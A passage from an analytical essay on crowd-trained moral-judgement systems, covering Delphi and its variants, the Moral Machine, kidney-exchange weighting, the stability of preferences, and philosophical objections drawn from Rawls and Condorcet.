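The developers tried to fill the gaps with Delphi+, a version trained on corrected queries from the public demo. They found some of the queries by searching for keywords about gender and race. The workers' corrections produced about 200,000 pairs of queries and answers, which the developers added to the Norm Bank. When workers disagreed about a query, the developers kept the different answers.

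The error rate on the rights probe fell from 1.30 to 0.68 per cent with the original wording, and from 0.19 to 0.14 per cent with "should". The changes for the original wording were uneven:

| Identities grouped by | Delphi, % wrong | Delphi+, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth or class | 6.07 | 2.02 |
| Continent of origin | 2.96 | 2.30 |
| Country of origin | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Politics | 1.05 | 0.53 |
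| Nationality | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Disability | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Religion | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Appearance | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 0 | 0 |

The result for religion got worse, but the percentages are so small that this probably means only one or two more errors. Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed, so the main drawback was the time the workers spent.

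This kind of repair depends on people having already asked the relevant questions. About 59,000 of the 78,131 queries concerned gender, race or another identity, which may explain why the model improved on the rights probe, a test about identities. Those gains are little evidence that Delphi+ is any better at judging whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. To cover medical emergencies this way, a developer would first need thousands of people to submit questions about them.

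### Delphi-Hybrid

Delphi-Hybrid, which combines judgements with rules, leaves Delphi unchanged and checks Delphi's answers against one another. It splits and rephrases the query, then uses a model called COMET to predict unstated facts. For a query about shooting a bear to save your child, COMET's predictions include that the shooter needed a gun and that the bear dies.

Software then counts the words in these guesses that relate to Bernard Gert's ten moral principles, and hand-written rules turn the counts into verdicts. One rule treats an event as probably neutral if the guesses point more strongly to "protect consciousness" than to "do not kill", because killing may be justified to save lives. The developers used Gert's principles to show that the method works but did not endorse them, and other principles could replace them.

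The verdicts form the points of a graph, and a line connects any two that contradict each other. The system decides which verdicts to keep by making this sum as large as possible:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair of verdicts i and j, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. Keeping a verdict therefore adds its weight to the total but subtracts one point for each kept verdict that it contradicts.

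For "mass genocide for greater good", the graph that Jiang and colleagues show has 11 verdicts:

| What the verdict is about | Source | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original query | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| Two rephrasings of the query | Delphi | Negative | 3 each |
| "Mass genocide" | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| "Achieve a greater good" | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
| Killing, impartiality and moral tone, with two verdicts on each | Rules | Negative | 1 each |

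Suppose the neutral verdict contradicts all nine negative ones. Keeping it would gain three points and lose nine, so the system drops it. Dropping the nine negative verdicts instead would lose their combined weight of 13 points. The positive verdict on achieving a greater good has a weight of only 1, so the system drops it too if it contradicts more than one of the remaining verdicts. Even if the neutral and positive verdicts had both stayed, the final majority vote would still have been negative, with nine negative verdicts, one neutral and one positive.

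The rules weren't really needed here, because three of Delphi's own five verdicts were already negative. Delphi got one wording wrong and two rephrasings right, and the method should work well for such errors. But if Delphi gives the same wrong answer to every wording and no rule applies, the graph will contain no contradiction to resolve. Eating with the left hand in India may be such a case.

The developers tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged queries from the demo that were hard for Delphi, using the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on these, which is only about four more correct answers in every hundred, and 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank examples. It also runs several models many times to answer one question, but a user can see which verdicts led to the answer and change a rule they disagree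 with, which is useful when the answer is wrong.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the queries are hard. Delphi-Hybrid is the better system if they all are, but if only one in a hundred is, its overall accuracy is about 1.9 points lower than Delphi's, and a developer who looked only at the average would reject it.

### Why an average says little about rare cases

The same problem affects Delphi's headline score. Consider a hypothetical test in which 99 per cent of the items are everyday ones and 1 per cent involve high stakes, such as whether to withhold treatment from a patient. Suppose the model gets 93.5 per cent of the everyday items right, which was Delphi's score with merged classes, and 50 per cent of the high-stakes ones. Its average is

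0.99 × 93.5 + 0.01 × 50 = 93.1 per cent

A hospital that used this model only for high-stakes decisions would get the right answer half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers.

If the model were perfect on the high-stakes items, its average would rise only to 93.6 per cent. On a random sample of 1,000 items, chance alone can move a score of this size by about 1.5 points in either direction, so nobody could tell from the average whether the model was perfect at high-stakes questions or useless at them.

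Scoring the rare items separately solves this only if there are enough of them. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 high-stakes items. A model that gets a quarter of such questions wrong would still have roughly a one in 18 chance of getting all 10 right. The items would also have to resemble the decisions the hospital faces.

In results from Machidon and colleagues, Gemma 12B, a small open model from Google, matched the majority on 78.5 per cent of items overall and 91 per cent of those about common-sense morality. On the utilitarian items, which ask which of two options is better for overall welfare, it scored 50.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. Those items made up a fifth of the test, so the weakness was easy to find. If they had made up 1 per cent, the weakness would have lowered the average by less than half a point.

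An average also counts all mistakes equally. Calling a harmless drum practice rude lowers Delphi's score as much as approving of genocide. A developer could give serious mistakes more weight, but deciding how much more is itself a moral judgement.

Stricter scoring can expose mistakes that a simple average hides. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 training examples from each part of ETHICS and tested it on the rest. On the justice questions, Delphi got credit only if it correctly judged all four slightly different versions of a scenario. It did so for 55.6 per cent of these groups, and for 43.3 per cent in a harder test set. If its errors were independent, a group score of 55.6 per cent would correspond to judging about 86 per cent of single items correctly. The group score is more relevant to someone who needs the model to notice which detail matters.

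### What tests of moral competence omit

Delphi's tests are fairly typical of the field. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as a crowd label. Sixty-six used fixed sets of cases. This creates a further problem for newer models, which may have been trained on the public test questions.

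Their main complaint is that the cases come "prepackaged". Someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts and put them in a short description. By their count, only one paper gave a model a raw stream of information and left it to find the relevant facts. They compare the usual practice to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. "Helping a friend spread fake news" is easy to judge because it contains the words "fake news". An assistant that handles someone's email would see only a friend asking for help with a post, and would have to work out that the post was false.

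Real cases also lack information, but only three of the papers tested whether a model can detect when it needs more information before judging. The clearest example is ClarifyDelphi, a system that generates follow-up questions. Most tests couldn't measure this ability because they allow the model only one reply to a fixed description.

Snoswell and colleagues also object to using reference answers at all. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so no single answer is correct. Different ways of combining people's judgements give different results, and the combined judgements may contradict one another. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it gives verdicts within an acceptable range, has adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Only 10 of the papers tested whether verdicts fell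 within an acceptable range, while 28 measured consistency.

This is a good argument about hard cases, but Delphi's worst failures were on easy ones. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, and genocide is surely one. An ordinary test with reference answers would have caught the approval of genocide if it had included enough such questions. A consistency test would find the drum practice error without any crowd labels, because we can tell that 12:15 and 12:30 should get the same answer without knowing the correct hour for drumming.

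The other large omission is that none of the papers checked whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its verdicts, though about half asked models to justify them. The newer study by Machidon and colleagues doesn't check this either, but it compares the reasons people and models give.

In one test item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The reply is "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to paying the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models seem to have reacted to the theft rather than the question about the toll. A test that counts only verdicts would score this as perfect agreement, but the same reaction could lead a model to reject a good excuse because of a shocking but irrelevant detail.

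## Learning one choice rule from votes: vehicles and kidneys

The best-known choice rules with weights learned from people's votes on pairs of cases are for driverless cars and kidney exchanges. The mathematics is similar in both, but the kidney researchers made a more modest and more defensible claim about where their rule applies.

### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the Moral Machine online in June 2016. Each dilemma on the website shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses between two possible outcomes. In one example, the car kills either a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or its passengers, including a girl and an elderly man.

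A session has 13 dilemmas. There are two each on species, number of victims, gender, age, fitness and social status, and one is random. The dilemmas also vary in whether the car must swerve, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in Nature in 2018, after the site had collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to save humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

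The researchers also grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their answers were. People in North America and much of Europe were more inclined to let the car stay on course. People in a cluster of East Asian and Islamic countries had a weaker preference for the young and a stronger one for law-abiding people. People in Latin American and French-speaking countries more often favoured women, the young, the fit and people of high status. Respondents from poorer countries were more lenient towards jaywalkers.

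These are descriptive claims about people who visited a website. LaCroix (2022) notes in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that such a sample over-represents people in countries with easy internet access. A world average also hides the regional differences. A car that followed it would favour the young over the old more strongly than respondents in China did.

### A voting system for cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed turning these votes into a rule that a car could apply. They used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters. Their system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls, doctors or dogs and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

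The system starts by learning a set of weights for each voter. To score an outcome, it multiplies each feature by the voter's weight for that feature and adds up the results. The model then assumes that the voter chooses outcome x over outcome z with probability

P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 84 per cent. The system then averages each weight across all the voters. In an emergency, the car would score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest-scoring one.

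Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in the averaged model, this outcome would also win or tie for first place under many common voting rules. Voting rules often pick different winners, but here nobody has to choose among these rules. However, the proof assumes the averaged model, so it doesn't show that averaging is the right way to combine voters' judgements.

Suppose two voters' weights each put outcome A ahead of outcome B by 0.2 points, and a third voter's weights put A behind by 1 point. The average difference is −0.2, so the car chooses B, although two of the three voters lean towards A. In this model, the third voter's larger number means that their choices follow the features more consistently, not necessarily that they care more.

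The system's reported accuracy of 98.2 per cent for choices between two outcomes is how often the averaged model picked the same winner as a slower calculation that sampled from the individual voters' models. With ten outcomes, the figure was 95.1 per cent. The averaged model therefore gives nearly the same results as the slower calculation, but this test doesn't measure how often either one matches what the voters would really choose. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check this, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would collectively pick.

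The models of individual voters are probably rough, since each voter supplied only about 14 comparisons, roughly one session. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, the learned models led to the correct group choice 74.6 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 88.2 per cent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that much of the noise cancels out across so many voters, which is plausible if the errors are random.

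They also describe a related project with better data. A food charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, had a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees vote on who should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. These voters also knew the work and had a stake in it, unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine.

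The car system uses the votes only when the car has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what it should do. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that using gender or profession to decide who dies is contentious, and that the dilemmas omit probabilities and degrees of harm. This omission is serious because a real car could rarely predict that hitting a barrier would kill everyone inside.

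### Weights for kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Several countries, including the US and the UK, use software to find the swaps because there are too many combinations for a person to search.

Often more than one set of swaps gives the largest possible number of transplants. Suppose Ana and her donor could swap with either Ben's pair or Carl's pair. Ana's donor has only one kidney to give, so either Ben or Carl will miss out. Standard software chooses between them arbitrarily.

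Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgements to make it instead. They asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 responses for it and 10 against, though the question had given age as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against) came next.

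The researchers then made up patients who differed in these three ways. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems, and before diagnosis drank either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. This gives eight profiles, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 workers each chose one patient from every pair, making 8,092 choices.

To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches:

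P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of profiles A and B. Only their ratio matters, so the researchers gave the most popular profile a weight of 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen, % of comparisons | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77 | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63 | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56 | 0.070 |
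| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44 | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36 | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24 | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6 | 0.003 |

In both age groups, respondents preferred a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker who was otherwise healthy.

The weights reflect how many people prefer one patient to another, not how much better they think it is to save that patient. Suppose patient A has a weight of 1 and patient B has a weight of 0.25. The formula gives 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, so 80 per cent of people would favour A. The top two profiles in the table are close to this case, at 81 per cent. It doesn't follow that saving A is four times as important as saving B. If everybody thought saving A was only slightly better, B's weight would still be close to zero.

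A rule that always picks the higher weight also gives A priority every time, although a fifth of people favour B. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) objected to this in the earlier study and proposed estimating the distribution of preferences across the population instead. The software draws a set of weights at random from that distribution each time a new pair joins the exchange, so a patient like B would sometimes come first.

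In simulations, this method chose patients who ranked higher on average in the sampled preferences, without reducing the number of transplants. The test favours the method, because the software maximised scores from the same samples that determined the ranks. Still, the method gives minority views some influence, though that doesn't settle whether B should prefer a one-in-five chance to an equal lottery.

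### What breaking ties does

In the study by Freedman and colleagues, the weights only break ties. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, without using the weights. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight among those that give Q transplants. Two of the least popular patients would therefore always take priority over one of the most popular. This limit is sensible because respondents compared one patient with another, never one with two, so their answers are not evidence about how to weigh the number of patients against their profiles.

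Although the weights only break ties, they greatly affect some patients' chances of a match. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the software used the weights. A patient's profile hardly affected the chance of a match without the weights, but when the software used them, patients with the most popular profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. Most of this difference came from pairs who are hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient.

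The researchers also tried weights that kept the same order but were almost equal, falling from 1 to 0.993. The results barely changed. This means small errors in the weights don't matter unless they change the order, but it also means a narrow majority for one profile over another can have about the same effect as near-unanimity.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

Fitting a rule to one survey means assuming that people would answer much the same way next week. Several of the kidney researchers later tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They invited people to up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated six comparisons in each, changing only the order in which the information appeared. In the larger of their two studies, of 52 people, respondents departed from their usual choice at most 1 per cent of the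 time on three easy comparisons and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial ones, and only five people never changed an answer.

This inconsistency doesn't seem to come from haste. On one controversial comparison, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. That is a problem for fitting a rule, because close calls also provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

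Variation in people's answers is a particular problem for active learning, in which software chooses the next question based on what it would learn from the answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore warns developers to consider how much answers are likely to vary before they use active learning.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible comparisons on average, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached just 89 per cent.

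A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. The 404 people it analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The researchers then trained a model on each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

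Many people's fitted rules became simpler from one session to the next, with more weight on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they really thought, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone, because they don't include people's reasons.

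Instability in people's judgements is a bigger problem for a model of one doctor's judgement than for a public survey, because random changes should largely cancel out when a developer adds up thousands of votes. It would still matter in a survey if many people changed their minds in the same direction.

Simple weights can also misdescribe how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. A rule with a single weight per child would give a patient with three children three times as much credit for dependants as a patient with one, but these respondents would give both the same credit and decide on other grounds.

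*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can represent this. It learns how a person simplifies each feature, then combines the simplified features to choose a patient. It predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models. Its main advantage is probably that a person can read the learned rule and object to it.

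Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions during the conversation, and six said they were unsure about their decisions. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

### Objections to taking rules from dilemmas

What people prefer can differ from what a car ought to do, even if their votes are perfectly stable. LaCroix argues that researchers who score a system against the Moral Machine data are using survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. If most visitors would spare an executive rather than a homeless person, a car that does the same has only predicted their choice correctly. LaCroix notes that Awad described the original experiment as purely descriptive, yet Awad also helped propose the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues were open about this change of purpose,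 writing that their work began when they realised the data could be used to automate decisions as well as to help explain people's choices.

LaCroix also considers this a misuse of thought experiments. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in 1967, in a discussion of abortion and the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm a person intends from harm they merely foresee. She used the tram to think through that doctrine, and there was no agreed answer that an engineer could test a machine against.

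Two other critics reached similar conclusions in 2020. Etienne, whose argument LaCroix summarises, called the approach a dangerous basis for machine ethics because it relies on what is socially acceptable rather than what is fair or right. Etienne also warned that opinions about such dilemmas may be volatile, and the kidney experiments have since confirmed this for hard cases. The bioethicist John Harris objected that public agreement with a preference does not give anyone moral permission to program cars to act on it.

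The usual reply is that votes can inform policy without deciding it. Awad and colleagues took roughly this view in their Nature paper. They accepted that public preferences shouldn't necessarily settle policy, but argued that people may refuse to buy driverless cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they find the rules unacceptable. This is a good reason for a regulator to read the survey, but a weaker defence of the voting system, where the average does decide whenever the law and the engineering leave a choice open.

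In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition, though it allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. This position conflicts with Moral Machine respondents' strong preference for saving the young but leaves some room for their preference for saving more people. Developers could build the ban on personal features into the voting system as a legal constraint, but they would have to remove many of the features it uses.

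The car would also have to recognise those features. LaCroix recounts the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's software had classified her variously as a vehicle, a person and another object. Better detection might have saved her. Weights for doctors and executives would not have helped, because the system couldn't reliably identify her as a person.

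### Why the kidney rule is easier to defend

A kidney exchange faces the same choice that respondents saw in the survey. When two sets of transplants are equally large, some patients will miss out whichever is chosen, and the software can confirm that no larger set exists. The patients' ages and medical histories are on file, and a person has time to check them. A car, however, would have a fraction of a second to establish that it had no other option and to identify who would die in each case.

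The kidney rule also puts a principle above the votes, since no weight can reduce the number of transplants. The respondents helped choose which factors the rule could consider. Most did not find race an acceptable factor, for example, so the researchers left it out. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no say over whether gender or social status should appear in the dilemmas.

Even so, neither survey gave people an easy way to say that both patients should have an equal chance. One asked every respondent to name attributes that ought to count, and the other asked them to pick one of two patients each time. The votes are therefore poor evidence that ranking patients is better than drawing lots, and the choice between those two methods is what matters most to a 70-year-old with a rare match. Age is at least partly a medical matter in kidney allocation, because a younger patient may gain more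 years from a transplant, and US policy already takes age into account to some extent. The same argument is harder to make about a driverless car choosing between pedestrians.

Freedman and colleagues do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange. For that, they would want more than two possible ages, expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, and input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Their claim therefore covers only a method for breaking ties in kidney exchanges, which they have tested in simulations. It would not extend to battlefield triage merely because that also involves choosing between patients.

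## Whether a predicted judgement can serve as advice

A woman who asks a moral-judgement model whether to report her brother to the police wants to know what she ought to do. Even if the model predicted its crowd labels perfectly, she would learn only what the respondents would say. Talat and colleagues argue that better data and training can't solve this problem, and they call such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

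### The argument against any such model

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral verdict ranks some actions above others, so a system that issues verdicts makes normative claims, whatever its developer calls it.
2. Moral questions have no measured answer for the average of people's opinions to approach.
3. Moral views change through dissent and debate. A model that treats today's average as correct leaves no room for either.
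4. Nobody is accountable for the model's verdicts.

Talat and colleagues support the claim about ranking by pointing to the release paper's description of the Norm Bank as a moral textbook for machines. They argue that a purely descriptive model doesn't need a textbook and doesn't make decisions. They had made a similar point in their first rebuttal. The release paper highlighted outputs that three of its authors considered approximately correct, including advice not to drink coffee while pregnant. The developers' views on coffee were irrelevant if the aim was only to describe opinion.

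This is good evidence that the developers mixed the two kinds of claim, but it doesn't show that every such model must. A model can predict a judgement without making one, just as a journalist can report a guilty verdict without convicting anyone. The output "78 per cent of our US respondents would call this rude" would be a descriptive claim. Delphi's "it's rude" is different because it omits the respondents. The distinction also disappears when software acts on the output. The story-writing program described earlier picks whichever sentence Delphi scores highest, so the ranking is the decision, and relabelling the scores as opinion data wouldn't change which sentence is picked.

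In a well-known contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check by weighing the animal. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on crowd labels from those places could learn the prejudice, and its answers would closely match the average.

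They cite the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people, both of which began with people who disagreed with the prevailing view. They therefore call turning existing judgements into a normative model "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

A model that reported the spread of opinion would answer part of this objection. It could show that 3 per cent of respondents disagreed, but not whether they were early abolitionists or had misread the question. Delphi itself did little to suppress dissent, however, since the public spent weeks arguing with its verdicts. The worry about dissent is more serious when a verdict is built into other software and the people it affects never see it.

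### The developers' reply

In 2022, Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, answered the first rebuttal by pointing out that "normative" has a second meaning in social science, where it can describe any behaviour that is common, as smoking indoors once was in much of the world. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981. The researchers who run the survey report that most people in a country hold some view without endorsing that view themselves. Concluding that everyone should follow the majority requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer.

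The comparison with surveys would be more convincing if Delphi's output came with a sample and percentages, as survey results do. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to read intentions into machine-written language. They also cite research showing that people are more likely to think others should avoid an action if they believe most people avoid it. Reporting a norm can therefore strengthen it, though this is equally true of surveys.

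Jiang and colleagues' other main argument is that software without any moral sense also does harm. They doubt that regulation and human supervision can keep up with the speed and scale of modern AI systems. Talat and colleagues reply that a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and that developers can build safety features into AI in the same way.

Seat belts are a good model for handling dangers that engineers can specify in advance, but they are less helpful for hateful messages, because people keep inventing new ones and recognising them takes some sense of what is offensive. After training on just 100 examples from each of two hate speech datasets, Delphi outperformed the best comparison model by about 4 and 6 per cent. This is a reasonable case for using predicted judgements in a filter that flags messages for a moderator, but not for using them as moral advice, since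 the filter doesn't advise anyone on how to live.

The hybrid approach that Jiang and colleagues favour, which uses principles to correct the crowd's prejudices, is sensible if the model will influence anything. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim to be purely descriptive, since a survey that accurately records people's prejudices contains no error to correct. A developer who corrects the crowd is using a standard of right and wrong that didn't come from the crowd. Jiang and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a prescriptive standard for testing the model, and note that it excludes the opinions of anyone who supports slavery.

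The two sides are closer on what people should do with Delphi now. The 2022 paper states that it "should not be used" as an independent moral authority or a source of ethical advice for humans. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues instead write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor might give direct advice. "Not ready" suggests that improvement could solve the problem, which Talat and colleagues deny.

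### Rawls and the competent judge

Delphi's developers base their method on a 1951 proposal by John Rawls, which they describe as collecting many people's judgements on moral situations and looking for common patterns. This wasn't practical at the time, but crowdsourcing and neural networks have since made it practical.

The original procedure is much more demanding. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) wanted a reasonable way to decide between people's conflicting interests. His procedure starts by selecting competent judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of each case, look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own biases and be able to imagine each person's interests as if they were their own. Rawls defined competence independently of the judges' opinions, because otherwise their agreement with a principle couldn't count in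 its favour. He also rejected any definition based on race or class.

Many crowdworkers would probably qualify. The trouble is that nobody checked, and a one-line task gives people little opportunity to use these abilities.

Rawls then counted only "considered judgments", which competent judges make under certain conditions. The crowd labels in the Norm Bank meet some of these conditions but not others:

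| Rawls's condition | Crowd labels in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or fear from the decision | Probably met, since workers judged strangers |
| The conflict of interests is real, not hypothetical | Partly met: many situations came from real posts, but others are invented stories |
| A careful inquiry into the facts comes first | Not met: workers usually saw a line or two |
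| Everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side | Not met: a post's title gives one side at most |
| The judge feels certain | Unknown: Delphi's training data has no record of it |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times | Mostly untested, since most Social Chemistry rules had one annotator |
| The judge isn't systematically applying ethical principles | Probably met |

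Rawls also preferred cases that are fairly easy and likely to come up in ordinary life. The Norm Bank fits this preference well, since it includes everyday situations involving blenders and unanswered phone calls. The appeal to Rawls is therefore most plausible for everyday manners and least plausible for questions such as whether to withdraw life support.

The next stage is what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case, as the competent judges reached without them. Jiang and colleagues are right that he expected individual quirks to cancel out over many people and cases. But he also required the principles to be in ordinary language that an average competent person could grasp. Delphi may reproduce many of the judgements, but nobody can read its 11 billion parameters as principles.

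Matching competent judges' judgements is only one of Rawls's four tests for a moral principle. The judges must also come to accept the principle freely after criticism and open discussion. It must settle difficult cases to the satisfaction of nearly all of them. When it conflicts with some of their judgements, they should feel on reflection that those judgements were mistaken. Rawls's example is people who blame someone for a trait that the person couldn't have changed even by choosing to. They often withdraw the blame when somebody points out the rule against it. Delphi's "it's bad" comes without a rule, so a user who disagrees has none to reflect on.

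Rawls's 1951 paper already allowed a principle to overrule some judgements, though Jiang and colleagues describe correction by principles as something he added in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that ethical theory must "work from both ends". In his later method, reflective equilibrium, one revises principles and particular judgements in light of each other until they fit together. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't complete this process.

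Jiang and colleagues also use reflective equilibrium to answer another objection. Talat and colleagues argue that people's conflicting judgements can't yield a consistent normative system, so praising the diversity of the training data amounts to wanting a model that contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They are right about this, so the objection fails as a general claim. However, training resolves the conflicts mainly by how often each answer appears in the data, rather than by argument as philosophers do.

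The philosopher R. M. Hare criticised even Rawls's full procedure as subjectivist, and Peter Singer added a charge of relativism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls by arguing that he relies only on judgements that competent judges agree on, not on anyone's intuitions as such. Delphi's developers can't use this defence, because they have a crowd instead of competent judges. They don't really try to, since they leave prescriptive conclusions to further arguments outside their paper. Rawls therefore gives them a reason to collect people's judgements but not to follow the result.

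### Whether a large crowd is likely to be right

A different defence of crowd labels is that a large group can be right even if its members are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues give the example of guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses is closer to the true number than most single guesses. They suggest that someone who believes in objective moral truths could view averaging moral judgements in the same way, though they take no position themselves.

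The French mathematician Condorcet proved the best-known result of this kind in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If p is 0.45, it is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and asking one person at random would be much better. A larger crowd therefore magnifies whatever tendency its members have, including a tendency to be wrong.

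The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* stresses that these theorems need a standard of correctness that is separate from the vote. Dietrich notes that such a standard makes sense when a jury decides whether to convict, because the defendant either is or isn't guilty, but is more doubtful when voters choose between political candidates.

For a moral question, "right" could mean at least three things. One is matching what most people in the population think. In that case, a randomly chosen respondent is always more likely than not to be right, but the theorem concerns only sampling. As in the earlier example of the housemate's postcards, the 98 per cent has no bearing on whether the act is acceptable.

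"Right" could also mean objectively true. If there are moral truths, the theorem might apply, but nobody can check people's answers against them independently, so nobody can establish whether p is 0.6 or 0.45 on a disputed question. It was presumably below one half on slavery in societies where most people approved of it.

A more useful standard might be what the respondents would conclude if they knew all the facts and had heard from everyone involved, which is close to Rawls's idea. A developer could partly test this by giving some respondents more information and time to discuss a case, then comparing their final answers with the quick ones. A high rate of agreement would be some evidence that the quick answers are useful, but it wouldn't reveal a prejudice that remains after discussion.

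Independence also requires more than workers not speaking to one another, because they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and shared surroundings among the causes. Crowdworkers who read the same sentence all lack whatever fact it omits. Americans who have never heard that eating with the left hand is offensive in India will tend to misjudge it in the same way.

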